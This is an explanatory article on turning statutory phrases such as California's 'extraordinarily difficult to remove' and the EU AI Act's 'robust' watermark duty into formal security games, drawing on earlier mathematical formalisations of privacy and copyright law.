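# Turning Legal Robustness Requirements for AI into Testable Security Claims

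## What the laws ask for, and the security terms needed to read them

Legislators in California and the European Union now require companies that offer generative AI (systems that produce images, video, audio or text) to mark what those systems produce in a way that other people cannot easily undo. California's law, for example, calls for a mark that is "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove". This is a *robustness phrase*, meaning statutory wording that requires a protection to withstand removal, alteration or misuse but gives no test for whether it does. Computer security researchers use a stricter kind of statement, a *security claim*, which says that a protection fails no more often than a stated rate against a stated attacker under stated conditions. Those conditions include what the attacker has to work with and what counts as a failure. A company that has to comply with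 a robustness phrase, and a state attorney who has to prove a breach of it, both need something closer to a security claim. How far a robustness phrase can be turned into a security claim is an open question.

### California's AI Transparency Act

California enacted its AI Transparency Act (SB 942) in 2024. The original text, available in AGORA's online archive of AI legislation as *California AI Transparency Act (2024)* (2024), covered any person who creates a generative AI system that has more than 1,000,000 monthly visitors or users and is publicly accessible in California. Such a provider had to include a *latent disclosure* in the images, video and audio its system created. A latent disclosure is provenance information (information about where content came from) that is "present but not manifest", where "manifest" means easily perceived by a natural person. It had to convey the provider's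 name, the name and version of the system, the time and date, and a unique identifier, either directly or through a link to a permanent website. The disclosure also had to be detectable by the provider's own free detection tool and "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, to the extent it is technically feasible".

According to the law firm Morgan Lewis' briefing *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026), the Act does not cover AI-written text, and private persons cannot sue under it. Only the Attorney General, a city attorney or a county counsel can seek the civil penalty of $5,000 per violation. Each day of violation counts separately, so a provider that broke the law for a year would owe about $1.8 million if a court counted one violation a day. In 2025, the legislature moved the Act's operative date from 1 January 2026 to 2 August 2026.

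The wording that took effect that day lasted eight weeks. On 30 September 2026 an amending bill, SB 1000 (text hosted by the news organisation CalMatters, 2026), became law with immediate effect. It removed the one-million-user threshold, so the Act now covers the maker of any generative AI system that the public can access in California. It also ended the duty to offer users a visible label, among other changes listed in the law firm Morrison Foerster's briefing *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026).

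The robustness phrase changed too. The disclosure must now be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with", so the phrase covers tampering as well as removal. The feasibility qualifier, which in 2024 came after the robustness phrase and softened only that phrase, now comes at the start of the duty and applies to all of it. To the extent technically feasible, a provider must include a disclosure that meets all of the criteria. This could leave the standard where it was, since a provider still owes only what is feasible, or it could mean that a provider who cannot feasibly make a disclosure extraordinarily difficult to remove need not include one at all. The second reading would defeat the purpose of the Act, and a court would probably reject it, but the text does not quite exclude it.

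Under SB 1000, a provider whose system makes only "minor modifications" to a piece of content need not mark the result. The listed modifications are changes to brightness, contrast or color, sharpening, saturating, resizing, scaling, cropping, file format conversion, and the removal of background noise. Although the list resembles a set of edits that a mark should survive, no provision ties the robustness phrase to it. The legislature's findings do, however, mention provenance information that is "resilient to common transformations".

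*California AI Transparency Act* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a June draft of SB 1000, told legislators that watermarking was "in its infancy" and that common screenshot tools, compression software and image editors can strip watermarks relatively easily. The bill's author, Senator Becker, conceded in the same document that some marking methods "aren't yet robust enough to withstand adversarial exploitation". Given these admissions, how much the words "extraordinarily difficult" require depends mostly on the feasibility qualifier. If ordinary software can strip the best available mark, then on a plain reading a provider complies by using that mark.

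### The EU AI Act and the COPIED Act

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act, quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), requires providers to mark the output of their AI systems in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificially generated or manipulated. Their technical solutions must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible", with allowance for the type of content, what the solutions cost and the generally acknowledged state of the art. The duty covers text as well as images, audio and video.

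Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026, the day on which California's Act became operative. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, a page of questions and answers, gives a later date for the marking duty where a system was already on the market: 2 December 2026. Fines reach 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, though for small and medium-sized firms the lower figure is the ceiling. (The Act's ban on AI-made intimate imagery, also in effect from 2 December, contains a robustness phrase of its own, "reasonable and adequate" safeguards.)

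In guidelines of 20 July, the European Commission (2026) explained how it interprets the four adjectives. A solution is *effective* if it can detect its own marks and so let people tell the provider's AI content from other content. It is *reliable* if it does this accurately "in nominal conditions", that is, when nobody has interfered with the content. It is *robust* if it stays accurate under varying conditions, "covering both common alterations and adversarial attacks". It is *interoperable* if detection works across different providers' systems. The definition of robustness goes further than California's text by separating accidental damage from deliberate attack and including both. The definitions still contain no error rate, list of attacks or limit on the attacker's resources. Providers must meet all four requirements "to the legally required degree", which the Commission does not quantify.

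Under the guidelines, a solution is technically feasible if a provider can implement it with existing technology and engineering methods. The test is objective, so a small company cannot cite its own lack of staff or money to claim that a solution is infeasible. Providers do not have to use solutions that are not yet on the market. The state of the art means what practitioners accept as good practice based on consolidated findings. It may lag behind the newest research, and providers must keep adapting as it changes. The law firm Stephenson Harwood notes that the guidelines are not binding but are meant to shape how national authorities enforce the rules. Providers may rely on a voluntary EU code of practice to demonstrate compliance.

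A third wording comes from the COPIED Act (S. 4674), a US Senate bill that lapsed when the 118th Congress ended in January 2025. *AI Watermarking* (Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) quotes its central requirement, which is to take "reasonable security measures", to the extent technically feasible, to keep provenance information readable by software and "not easily removed, altered, or separated from the underlying content". "Not easily" is a much weaker requirement than California's "extraordinarily difficult", at least in ordinary English. The requirement also applies to the measures a company takes to protect the mark, rather than to the mark itself as in California, so a company could in principle comply and still see its marks removed. The bill would have treated a violation as a breach of a Federal Trade Commission rule against unfair or deceptive practices, and the Commission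 has long experience of judging whether security measures were reasonable.

### Watermarks, signed metadata and detectors

None of these texts prescribes a particular technology. Two are in common use, and they fail in different ways.

A *watermark* is a pattern embedded in AI output that a matching detector can find. For example, an image generator might imperceptibly shift the brightness of thousands of pixels in an arrangement that depends on a secret key. Some writers also use the word for visible logos and for any kind of label. Fábrega and colleagues found that bills use it in several of these senses, often without defining it. As of September 2025, they knew of only three companies that had deployed imperceptible watermarks: Google, Meta and Amazon.

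*Signed metadata* is a record stored in the same file as the content, with a digital signature that identifies who vouches for the record. For example, an image generator can attach a note that it made the picture on 3 May, and anyone who later changes the date to 4 May invalidates the signature. The best-known specification comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose steering committee includes Google, OpenAI and Sony. The signature exposes changes to the record but does not keep it attached, and a copy of the picture without the record is an ordinary picture. In the terms of California's amended phrase, signed metadata therefore protects well against attempts to "tamper with" the record but poorly against attempts to "remove" it. A watermark sits inside the content and is harder to separate from it, but it usually holds much less information. This makes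 the option of a link to a website useful when a statute requires a name, a version, a date and an identifier.

A *detector* is software that checks content for the mark. Amazon, for instance, offers a public detector that checks images sent by other programs and returns the result. Watermark detectors typically compute a score for how strongly the content matches the pattern, and report a watermark if the score passes a threshold.

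A *false positive* occurs when the detector reports a watermark in content that has none. If a detector with a *false-positive rate* of 1% examines a million photographs from ordinary cameras, it will wrongly flag about 10,000 of them. Editing usually weakens a watermark before destroying it, so lowering the detection threshold lets the detector recognise more damaged marks but also produces more false positives. A detector that flags everything can't be defeated by removing the watermark, so a figure for how many watermarks survive an attack means little without the false-positive rate. The rate can also affect a company's decision to deploy a watermark. OpenAI developed one for text and decided not to deploy it, and Fábrega and colleagues report that its stated reasons included concern about even a low false-positive rate and the ease of removing the mark.

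Forgeries are different from false positives. The Assembly committee's staff described how someone can run a genuine photograph through a generator that returns it unchanged except for an added watermark. The detector then correctly finds a watermark, and the public wrongly concludes that the event in the photograph never happened. Fábrega and colleagues warn that most marking methods are vulnerable to a related attack, in which someone with enough marked content can learn to add the mark to any content they choose. A phrase about removal does not cover forgery, but "tamper with" might, depending on how a court reads it.

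### How security researchers describe an attack

A *threat model* is a description of an attacker's goal, knowledge, access and resources. For example, the attacker might be a person who wants to pass off an AI image as a photograph, has read a published description of the watermark but does not have the secret key, can use the public detector, and owns one laptop. If any of these details changes, the same watermark may go from safe to useless. A claim that a protection is secure is therefore incomplete without a threat model.

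An *adaptive attack* is designed with knowledge of the particular protection it targets. For example, a researcher might study how one company's watermark spreads its pattern, then write software to disturb that pattern. Cropping an image is not adaptive, because the operation is the same whatever watermark the image carries. A laboratory can run a fixed list of edits on any product and compare the scores, but good scores are weak evidence that the product will resist an attacker who has studied it. The Commission's pairing of "common alterations" with "adversarial attacks" roughly matches this distinction between fixed edits and adaptive attacks, though an adversarial attack need not be adaptive.

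A *security game* is a formal test in which an attacker interacts with a system under fixed rules and wins if a stated condition is met. In the textbook game for encryption, the attacker submits two messages, receives the encrypted form of one chosen at random, and has to say which it was. Random guessing wins half the time, and the encryption is secure if no attacker with realistic computing power does noticeably better than that. The game replaces a vague aim ("nobody can read the message") with a specific event, the attacker choosing correctly, and a probability for it.

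Games about removal need a *quality constraint*, which the encryption game does without. Under this rule, a removal counts only if the content stays about as good as before. Otherwise an attacker could win by replacing a picture with a black rectangle, which contains no watermark. Whoever defines the game must also choose how to measure "about as good", and that choice can change who wins.

### Forty-three legislative documents

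Fábrega, Bhattacharya, Christ and Park collected evidence that California's phrase is typical.

Fábrega and three colleagues built a corpus covering 1 January 2022 to 3 January 2025, when the 118th Congress ended. They searched three trackers of American legislation (from the Brennan Center, the National Conference of State Legislatures and Public Citizen) and the repositories of the European Parliament and Council, using terms such as "watermark", "provenance", "deepfakes" and "synthetic content". They also searched several agencies' websites for guidance and similar papers. After dropping one irrelevant result, they had 49 documents, of which 43 were legislative: 32 from 18 American states, ten federal bills and the EU AI Act. Only seven of the 43 had become law.

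Two of the researchers then coded the texts inductively, drawing up their categories as they read instead of starting from a fixed list. They worked through 31 documents together in six rounds and arrived at 56 codes under 13 themes. Their agreement was 0.86 on Cohen's kappa, a statistic that corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. They then coded the remaining documents independently and met as needed to discuss issues that came up.

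The drafters were more precise about a label's appearance and content than about its robustness. Twenty-four documents regulate the label's appearance, such as its font size or position, and 29 specify information it must contain. Only ten mention robustness, all in general terms. An Illinois bill, for example, called for disclosures that are "permanent or unable to be easily removed". None of the 43 documents mentions any other technical property, such as false-positive rates or resistance to forgery. Fourteen documents require some form of imperceptible disclosure, but only two of them mention that somebody has to detect it.

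Six of the ten add a qualifier such as "as technically feasible". Fábrega and colleagues call the result a moving target, because what is feasible changes as the technology develops. A mark that met the standard when a company adopted it may fall short a year later, even if neither the mark nor the law has changed. They add that there is often no single "most robust" option. One image watermark may survive cropping but not compression, while another does the reverse, so a developer can't choose between them on robustness alone. Robustness also competes with image quality, since the most robust visible watermark would cover the whole picture. The researchers doubt that legislators meant this or that a court would read a statute that way, but they conclude that the standard remains unclear. As one remedy, they mention that a statute could name the property and leave a standards body to specify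 it.

The study also found a legal obstacle to testing. Seven bills would have prohibited removing disclosures, and only Ohio's limited the ban to removal for the purpose of concealing that content is AI-generated. Researchers test a watermark's robustness by trying to remove it, so a broad ban could make it illegal to collect evidence of compliance.

The counts need some care because most of the 43 documents are bills that failed, the selection depends on the trackers and search terms, and the set omits everything after January 2025, including SB 1000 and the Commission's guidelines. Those two texts still fit the pattern fairly well. SB 1000 added a mention of tampering but no test, and the guidelines added adversarial attacks but no numbers.

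### What the phrases leave open

How difficult a mark is to remove depends on who is removing it. A person who posts a picture to a site that compresses it may destroy the mark without knowing it existed. A fraudster may try to remove it with an editing program, while a specialist may build an adaptive attack. Removal could be "extraordinarily difficult" for the first two but not for the specialist. If the specialist then publishes the attack as a free tool, the fraudster gains the same ability.

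The attacker's access is the only element that the laws partly settle, perhaps unintentionally. California requires each provider to offer a free, public verification tool that other software can call. Anyone who alters an image can therefore check whether the mark is still there and, if it is, try again. The Act lets providers impose reasonable limits on access to prevent misuse. The European Commission would ideally like detection to run on the user's own device, which would give the attacker a working detector and leave providers unable to count the queries. Testing robustness only against attackers who have no detector would not reflect the conditions that either law creates.

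"Difficult" and "easily" seem to refer to *attacker effort*, which is the time, skill, knowledge, access and equipment needed to defeat a protection. Neither word has a unit, and these kinds of effort cannot be converted into one another. An attack may take a week of expert work the first time and a few seconds on a rented computer every time after that, and the statutes do not specify which figure counts.

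None of the three wordings sets a limit on damage to the content. Some limit must be implicit, because no mark can survive the destruction of the picture, but the amount of damage an attacker will tolerate depends on what the picture is for. A mark that survives every edit short of visible blurring might be adequate against someone forging news photographs but useless against someone making small profile pictures, who can accept more blurring.

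The phrases also don't specify how often removal may succeed. Read literally, "permanent" allows no failures, while "extraordinarily difficult" might allow one in a hundred or one in a million. It is also unclear what a single stripped image would prove in court, since almost any standard short of permanence allows some failures. Even a stated success rate per attempt would not be enough, because an attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt at removal succeeds 1% of the time, independently of the others, an attacker who makes 300 attempts has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, and can use a public detector to identify which attempt succeeded.

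## Earlier legal standards turned into mathematical definitions

Computer scientists have rewritten vague legal wording as precise definitions before, mostly in privacy and copyright law. These laws forbid an outcome, such as identifying a person in a published dataset, but don't specify how much effort to assume someone will put into causing it. California's "extraordinarily difficult to remove" standard has much the same gap.

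A mathematical definition is a *necessary* condition for legal compliance if nobody can comply without meeting it, in which case failing it proves a breach. It is a *sufficient* condition if everyone who meets it complies, in which case passing it proves compliance. A driving licence, for example, is necessary for driving legally but not sufficient, because a licensed driver may be drunk. A definition that matched the law exactly would be both necessary and sufficient. Altman, Cohen and colleagues (2021), in *What a Hybrid Legal-Technical Analysis Teaches Us About Privacy Regulation*, consider an exact match impossible for a regulation like the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), because its drafters left key concepts under-specified to fit many situations.

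### Student records as a game

The US Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act of 1974 (FERPA) generally bars schools from disclosing personally identifiable information from education records without consent, though they may publish de-identified data. Under the regulations, information is identifying if it would let "a reasonable person in the school community", with no personal knowledge of the relevant circumstances, identify a student with reasonable certainty. In *Bridging the Gap Between Computer Science and Legal Approaches to Privacy*, Nissim, Bembenek and colleagues (2018) read this phrase as a description of an attacker and built a security game around it.

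The attacker first chooses the students' directory information (names, ages and other details that a school may publish) and states how likely each student is to have each private attribute. The attacker also picks one student, say Bill, and one question about him, such as whether he failed an exam. The game then draws every student's private data at random from the stated probabilities, runs the school's statistical computation on the data and shows the attacker the result. The attacker wins by answering the question about Bill correctly.

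An attacker can win the game even if the school leaked nothing. If 80% of students failed, an attacker who has seen no results can guess "failed" and be right 80% of the time. Nissim and colleagues therefore compare the game with a second one in which the attacker sees no output. If an attacker can win the second game with probability *p*, seeing the output may raise that probability to at most *p* × (1 + ε), where ε is a small number called the privacy loss parameter. With ε at 0.01, a 50% chance may rise to at most 50.5%. They multiply by a factor because adding a fixed amount would expose people with rare traits. For a trait that one student in 10,000 has, adding 0.01 would let the attacker's chance rise about a hundredfold.

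Where FERPA allowed more than one reading, the researchers usually took the stricter one. The Department of Education had explained that the "reasonable person" was not meant to describe an attacker's technical skill, so the game puts no limit on skill, computing power or motivation. Schools differ in what they publish as directory information, so the game lets the attacker choose it. No real attacker has that power, but a computation that withstands this attacker also withstands weaker, realistic ones. A few choices were less strict. The attacker in the main version must pick a target before seeing the result and sees only one release, though an appendix sketches how to relax both limits. The game also assumes that one student's attributes reveal nothing about another's, which is not true of twins.

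The researchers then proved that every computation with *differential privacy* meets their definition. Differential privacy is a mathematical standard that requires the results of an analysis to be almost equally likely whether or not any one person's data is included. In practice, this means adding random noise. Their definition is meant as a sufficient condition for complying with FERPA, so a school that uses a differentially private computation has a strong argument that it complies, though a school that uses another method may also comply.

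Nissim and colleagues did not set ε. They expect a "societal-technical process" to settle its value, much as statisticians settled on 5% as a conventional level of uncertainty. Their task was also easier because FERPA describes an attacker. The US health-privacy rule lets an expert certify that the risk of identification is "very small" but has no comparably explicit description of who might attempt it, so Nissim and colleagues expect the rule to be harder to model. California's watermark phrase is closer to the health rule than to FERPA.

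### Singling out under the GDPR

The GDPR does not restrict the use of anonymous information, so companies have a strong incentive to claim that their data is anonymous. Under Recital 26, an explanatory remark in the regulation, whether data is anonymous depends on the means "reasonably likely to be used, such as singling out", to identify a person. The regulation uses the term "singling out" only there and does not define it.

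Cohen and Nissim (2019), in *Towards Formalizing the GDPR's Notion of Singling Out*, looked for the meaning of "singling out" in two opinions of the Article 29 Working Party, an EU advisory body on data protection. In those opinions, a person is identified when someone can distinguish them from all other members of a group. A description such as "the man wearing a black suit" may be enough, even without a name. The size of the group matters because a common surname singles out nobody in a whole country but may single out a pupil in a classroom.

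Cohen and Nissim defined only a necessary condition for anonymisation. A method that permits singling out can't anonymise data, but preventing singling out may not be enough, because the Working Party also lists two other risks, linking records and inferring facts about people. Cohen and Nissim therefore treated ambiguity in the opposite way from the FERPA work, making it hard for an attack to count as singling out so that any attack that did count would be a clear failure. They assume that the dataset is a random sample from some population and that the attacker knows nothing about the particular people in it except what the published output reveals. Real attackers often know more and real data is messier, but a method advertised as safe for all data against all attackers must at least be safe under these assumptions.

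The obvious definition would forbid any output that lets an attacker write a description matching exactly one person in the dataset. Cohen and Nissim call such a match *isolation*, and they show that no method can prevent it. Take a dataset of 365 random people and the description "born on 15 March", and assume that all birthdays are equally likely. The chance that exactly one person matches is

365 × (1/365) × (364/365)^364 ≈ 37%.

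An attacker can therefore isolate someone more than a third of the time without looking at any published data. More generally, if a description fits a share *w* of the population and the dataset has *n* people, it isolates someone by luck with probability *n* × *w* × (1 − *w*)^(*n*−1). This probability peaks at roughly 37%, when *w* is 1/*n*, and falls towards zero as the description becomes rarer. For 365 people and a description that fits one person in a million, it is about 0.04%. If an attacker isolates someone with a description that rare in 10% of attempts, luck is not a plausible explanation, so the published output must have helped.

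In the final definition, an attacker *predicate singles out* a person by using the output to produce a very rare description that matches exactly one record, with a probability significantly higher than the baseline for descriptions that rare. (A "predicate" is a yes-or-no test, here of whether a record fits the description.) A method of publishing data is secure if no attacker can do this, whatever population the data came from.

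Cohen and Nissim then tested two well-known techniques. The first, *k-anonymity*, makes records less precise until each one matches at least *k* − 1 others. For example, it might replace the postcode 91015 and birth year 1972 with the ranges 91010–91019 and 1970–1975. The Working Party had concluded that k-anonymity removes the risk of singling out.

To attack k-anonymity, an attacker takes the published description of one group of *k* people and adds an arbitrary condition that about one person in *k* would satisfy. The combined description isolates one member of the group with a probability of at least about 37%, or about 41% for a group of five. The group's description is often so detailed that almost nobody else in the population fits it, and the combined description is at least as rare, so the baseline probability is close to zero. Some versions of k-anonymity are weaker still, because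 the publisher sorts the records and releases the first and last of each group as the ends of a range, which lets the attacker read real records directly from the output.

The attack depends on the group descriptions being rare, so a very coarse k-anonymous table might resist it. Cohen and Nissim expect the descriptions to usually be rare, because publishers try to keep as much detail as they can. Their definition allows an attacker unlimited computing power, which goes beyond means "reasonably likely to be used". However, the attack on k-anonymity runs efficiently and does not need unlimited power.

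Differential privacy passed because its noise prevents an attacker from learning something specific to the dataset rather than the population, such as a very rare description that fits someone in the dataset. The Working Party had written only that singling out "may not" be a risk with differential privacy. For both techniques, the mathematical results went against the official guidance.

Meeting the definition does not show that a method protects privacy well. Altman and colleagues point out that differential privacy meets it even with ε at 50, where it gives little protection. At that setting, one person's data can make a result more likely by a factor of e^50, or about 5 × 10^21. Security can also be lost when a publisher combines releases. An exact count, such as the number of people in a dataset who smoke, is secure by itself, but a modest number of such counts can let an attacker single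 someone out. Cohen and Nissim constructed two methods that are each secure alone but fail together. One publishes a secret key derived from part of the data, and the other publishes a person's record encrypted with that key.

The paper concludes that the definition is suitable for disqualifying a technology, since failing it is strong evidence that a method does not meet the GDPR's standard for anonymising personal data in general. Passing it does not show compliance, so anyone who wants to approve a technology must add other requirements.

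### Deletion and copyright

The GDPR also gives people a right to have their personal data erased, known as the right to be forgotten. In *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten* (2020), Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan defined what a company should achieve when it honours an erasure request. Like the FERPA game, their definition compares two situations, one where a person hands over data and later asks the company to delete it, and one where the person never handed it over. Deletion succeeds if the company's remaining records, and what outsiders have seen, are practically the same in both. A database that erases an entry but leaves a visible gap would fail.

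The framework covers "several, though not all" relevant aspects of typical data-processing systems, and the law also requires, for example, acting without undue delay. Sun, Guggenberger and Shastri (2026), in *Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten*, criticise treating the right as "just deletion". They count one penalty for breaches of the right every nine days and take this as a sign that engineers still oversimplify the duty. A proof of correct deletion would therefore support a company's case on only one part of the duty.

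In US copyright law, a court deciding whether one work copies another must judge whether the two are *substantially similar*. Scheffler, Tromer and Varia (2022), in *Formalizing Human Ingenuity*, found the courts' approaches often ill-defined or contradictory. They proposed comparing how much novelty someone would need to add to produce the later work with the original at hand and how much they would need without access to its copyrighted elements. If having the original greatly reduces the novelty needed, the later work probably took a lot from it. They applied the framework to several pivotal cases and obtained results consistent with the rulings.

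Checking a definition against decided cases is a useful test, but watermark law has no rulings to check against yet. Agreement with past rulings is weaker evidence than a correct prediction, because the outcomes were known in advance. Scheffler and colleagues offer their framework as an aid to courts and leave the decision to the judge.

### A copyright definition that proved too weak

Someone who writes the same sentence as another author without access to that author's work does not infringe copyright. In 2023 Vyas, Kakade and Barak used this principle to propose a standard for generative models called *near access-freeness*. Roughly, a model meets it if, for any copyrighted work and any prompt, its outputs are about as likely as they would be from a model trained without that work. They proposed that meeting this standard would be enough for a developer to claim protection against infringement.

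Aloni Cohen, who had worked with Nissim on singling out, showed in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) that a model can satisfy near access-freeness and still enable a user to copy a protected work word for word. Near access-freeness is therefore not sufficient to prevent such copying. The mistake was in the step from the formula to the law, not in the mathematics, so further proofs about the formula would not have exposed it.

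Cohen's replacement takes the user's conduct into account. It uses a *clean room*, a hypothetical setting in which the developer trained the model without a given work or anything derived from it. A user is *blameless* if their chance of copying the work with a clean-room model would be at most a small β. A training method gives *clean-room copyright protection* if blameless users' chance of copying with the real model is also small, at most κ. Someone who pastes a song into the prompt and asks for it back would copy it even in the clean room, so the guarantee does not cover them.

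β can't be zero, because even a monkey at a typewriter has some chance of reproducing a protected text. Nor can it be astronomically small, because copyright protects works with relatively little original expression, and short passages can recur by accident. Cohen's definition thus has the same kind of gap as the FERPA game, a number that someone has to choose on other grounds.

### Formulas and judges

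The two privacy projects used much the same method. The researchers read the statute, regulations and official guidance for clues about who the attacker is and what counts as harm. They resolved each ambiguity in whichever direction made their intended conclusion safer, and they stated whether passing or failing had legal weight. Nissim and colleagues gave the attacker extra powers because they wanted to show that a technique complies, while Cohen and Nissim made it harder for an attack to count because they wanted to show that a technique falls short. Anyone defining resistance to watermark removal would have to make the same choice, and would probably need two definitions, a lenient one for rejecting marks and a strict one for approving them.

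One objection to these definitions is that courts interpret a law by its purpose and context, not by a formula. Nissim and colleagues accept part of this. They consider ambiguity in a statute useful because it leaves room for value judgments and unforeseen circumstances. The review article *Anonymization* raises the more specific objection that the law treats anonymity as a property of data, often dependent on context, while Cohen and Nissim treat it as a property of the method that produced the data. A regulator might accept a table because only a few vetted researchers can see it, but the mathematical definition doesn't take access into account.

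Altman and colleagues reply that they want to give regulators formal tools for checking claims, not to replace legal judgment with mathematics. They argue that nobody can judge the risk by inspecting published data alone, because the risk depends on how the publisher derived that data from the original records. They also cite a commercial anonymisation tool that the French data-protection authority had certified as delivering "GDPR-level anonymity". Researchers later showed that the tool was vulnerable to attacks that reconstruct the underlying data.

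Nissim (2021), in *Privacy*, calls results of this kind "legal theorems", which somewhat overstates their authority. The theorem covers only the mathematics, and a court can reject the legal reading on which it depends. Altman and colleagues acknowledge this in discussing the conflict over k-anonymity. A regulator could declare the Working Party's guidance correct, in which case the mathematical model has to change; treat it as a rule for typical cases that allows exceptions; or accept that it was mistaken and revise it. Altman and colleagues favour revision here, and Cohen and Nissim add that the Working Party does not appear to have backed its view with any mathematical analysis.

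Precise definitions also give critics something specific to dispute. A critic might defend k-anonymity by counting an attack only if it succeeds much more than 37% of the time, however rare the description. Altman and colleagues answer with a method that rolls a die and publishes a random person's real record on a five or a six, and an invented record otherwise. This method would pass the critic's test even though it exposes someone a third of the time. A lawyer with no mathematical training can judge whether the GDPR should permit that.

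Altman and colleagues also turned their definition back into model language for regulations, guidance or contracts. Under this language, a technique is protective if, for every combination of characteristics in the data, at least one of two conditions holds. The first is that the output does not make isolating someone much more likely than the combination's frequency in the population would suggest. The second is that the combination is rare and the output only rarely allows someone to be isolated with it. They left policymakers to choose the two thresholds by weighing privacy against usefulness, but recommended setting "minimal frequency" between 0.1% and 1% and a "large relative increase" between 5% and 20%.

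## "Difficult to remove" written as a security game

Nissim and colleagues based the attacker in their game on US student-privacy rules, which describe the person who might identify a student. California's watermark phrase doesn't describe an attacker, but its words still correspond to parts of a game. "Remove" means that the detector no longer finds the mark and the content is still about as good as before, so an attacker who achieves both wins. "Difficult" becomes two numerical limits, one on the attacker's resources and one on how often an attack using those resources may succeed. The attacker is whoever tries to remove the mark, with some knowledge of the watermark and some access to the generator and the detector. Since 2023, cryptographers have published definitions for most of these parts, though they didn't write them for courts.

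### Erasing a mark without spoiling the content

*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) gives the most direct definition of removal. Its watermarking scheme has two algorithms. The first takes a generative model M and produces a secret key k and a marked model Mₖ. The second, Detectₖ, takes a prompt x and an output y and returns 1 if it finds the mark and 0 otherwise. A quality function Q scores how well y answers x, from 0 to 1.

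The attacker receives the prompt and a marked output y, and returns an altered output y′. The attacker *ε-breaks* the scheme if, for every model and every prompt,

Pr[ Detectₖ(x, y′) = 0 and Q(x, y′) ≥ Q(x, y) ] ≥ ε.

In words, the attacker has at least an ε chance of producing content that the detector does not flag and that is no worse than the original. A relaxed form replaces the quality condition with Q(x, y′) ≥ Q(x, y) − γ, where γ is the largest loss of quality that still counts as success. If γ is 0.05, an attacker who turns an image scoring 0.80 into an unflagged one scoring 0.75 still wins. The attacker's chance of success can't be expected to exceed 1 minus the false-positive rate, because the detector sometimes flags unmarked content by mistake.

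Q measures how well the output answers the prompt, regardless of how closely it resembles the original. A student who wants to hide the use of AI needs only another essay that would earn the same grade. This measure fits some of the harms that legislators worry about, since a fraudster who needs a convincing picture of a flooded street can use any such picture. It fits the word "remove" less well, because if the attacker ends up with a picture of a different street, a court would hardly say that the attacker had removed a mark from the first one. A legal test could measure likeness to the original instead, but the same watermark would then look stronger because the attacker would have fewer ways to win.

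Zhang and colleagues count a watermark as broken only if the attack works "for every model and every prompt", so an attack that works on all prompts but one does not break the scheme. They made the attacker's task this hard because they wanted to prove that, under certain assumptions, no watermark can withstand removal. A regulator who wants to approve a watermark instead needs a definition under which attacks fail on nearly all prompts. Zhang and colleagues also don't specify the attacker's budget. They require the attacker to be "computationally efficient" and leave the meaning to the context, except that the attacker must at least be able to query the marked model and run ordinary computations.

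They call a watermark *strong* if no such attacker can remove it without a significant loss of quality, and *weak* if it resists only a specified set of changes. California's phrase doesn't specify a set of changes, so on its face it requires a strong watermark.

### Error rates and undetectability

A company that advertises a provably secure watermark may have proved something other than resistance to removal. One possibility is low error rates. Zhang and colleagues define the false-negative rate as the chance that the detector misses an untouched output of the marked model. They calculate the false-positive rate over the random choice of key, so a guarantee about it needs no assumptions about how people write. But a scheme can have low error rates and no resistance at all. Their example is a model that ends every response with "This text was generated by an AI model", which anyone can delete.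 (Strictly, this example fails the false-positive condition, because a person could type the sentence. Appending a random code known only to the company would repair it.)

*Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2023) defines another possible property, *undetectability*, with its own game. A player can send any prompts to the ordinary model and to a second system, which is either the same ordinary model or the marked one. The player can choose each prompt after reading the earlier answers, and then guesses whether the second system is marked. The watermark is undetectable if no efficient player without the key does noticeably better than chance. The provider's tool has the key, so an undetectable watermark can still satisfy California's requirement that the tool detect it.

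Undetectability mainly protects quality. *SoK* (2024), a survey of AI watermarking, explains that if any efficiently computable measure rated marked content lower than unmarked content, a player could use that measure to tell the two systems apart. If the company later publishes the key, anyone can find the mark, but the content is as good as before. Undetectability is a demanding guarantee. According to *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (2025), any scheme that distorts a model's output is detectable, including well-known text watermarks by Kirchenbauer and colleagues and by Scott Aaronson.

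No undetectable watermark can mark every output. Christ and colleagues promise detection only when an output has enough *empirical entropy*, which is −log₂ of the probability that the model would produce exactly that output. One of 1,024 equally likely answers has 10 bits of entropy. If only one answer is possible, it has zero entropy, and any change made to mark it would be noticeable. Fábrega and colleagues' example is a request for the opening sentence of *Moby Dick*. They point out that bills tend to require a disclosure in every output, while technical definitions require one only under certain conditions. This is probably a smaller problem for California, whose law doesn't cover text, because image generators use a lot of randomness.

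### Surviving a stated class of edits

An error-correcting code adds redundancy to a message so that a reader can recover it after damage, much as a phone can still scan a smudged QR code. The redundancy is normally easy to see. In *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, Christ and Gunn (2024) constructed codes whose output looks random to anyone without the key, while the key holder can still correct errors.

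They turn such a code into a watermark by replacing some of a generator's random numbers with the code's output. To find the watermark, the detector estimates from the content which numbers the generator used and tries to decode them. *An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models* applies this to pictures. The type of image generator it uses starts with a long list of random positive and negative numbers (16,384 in Stable Diffusion 2.1) and gradually turns them into a picture. The watermark uses the code to set each number's sign and leaves its size unchanged.

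The definition of robustness names a *channel*, meaning a rule for how the content gets damaged. If m is the message and E the channel, then

Pr[ Decode(E(Encode(m))) = m ] ≥ 1 − (a negligible amount).

Christ and Gunn proved that their text watermark survives a channel that changes any fixed share of the symbols below one half and deletes any fixed share below 100%. The text must start with enough entropy and, for deletions, must not repeat itself much. The proof assumes that the channel makes these changes at random, whereas a person trying to remove the watermark would choose them.

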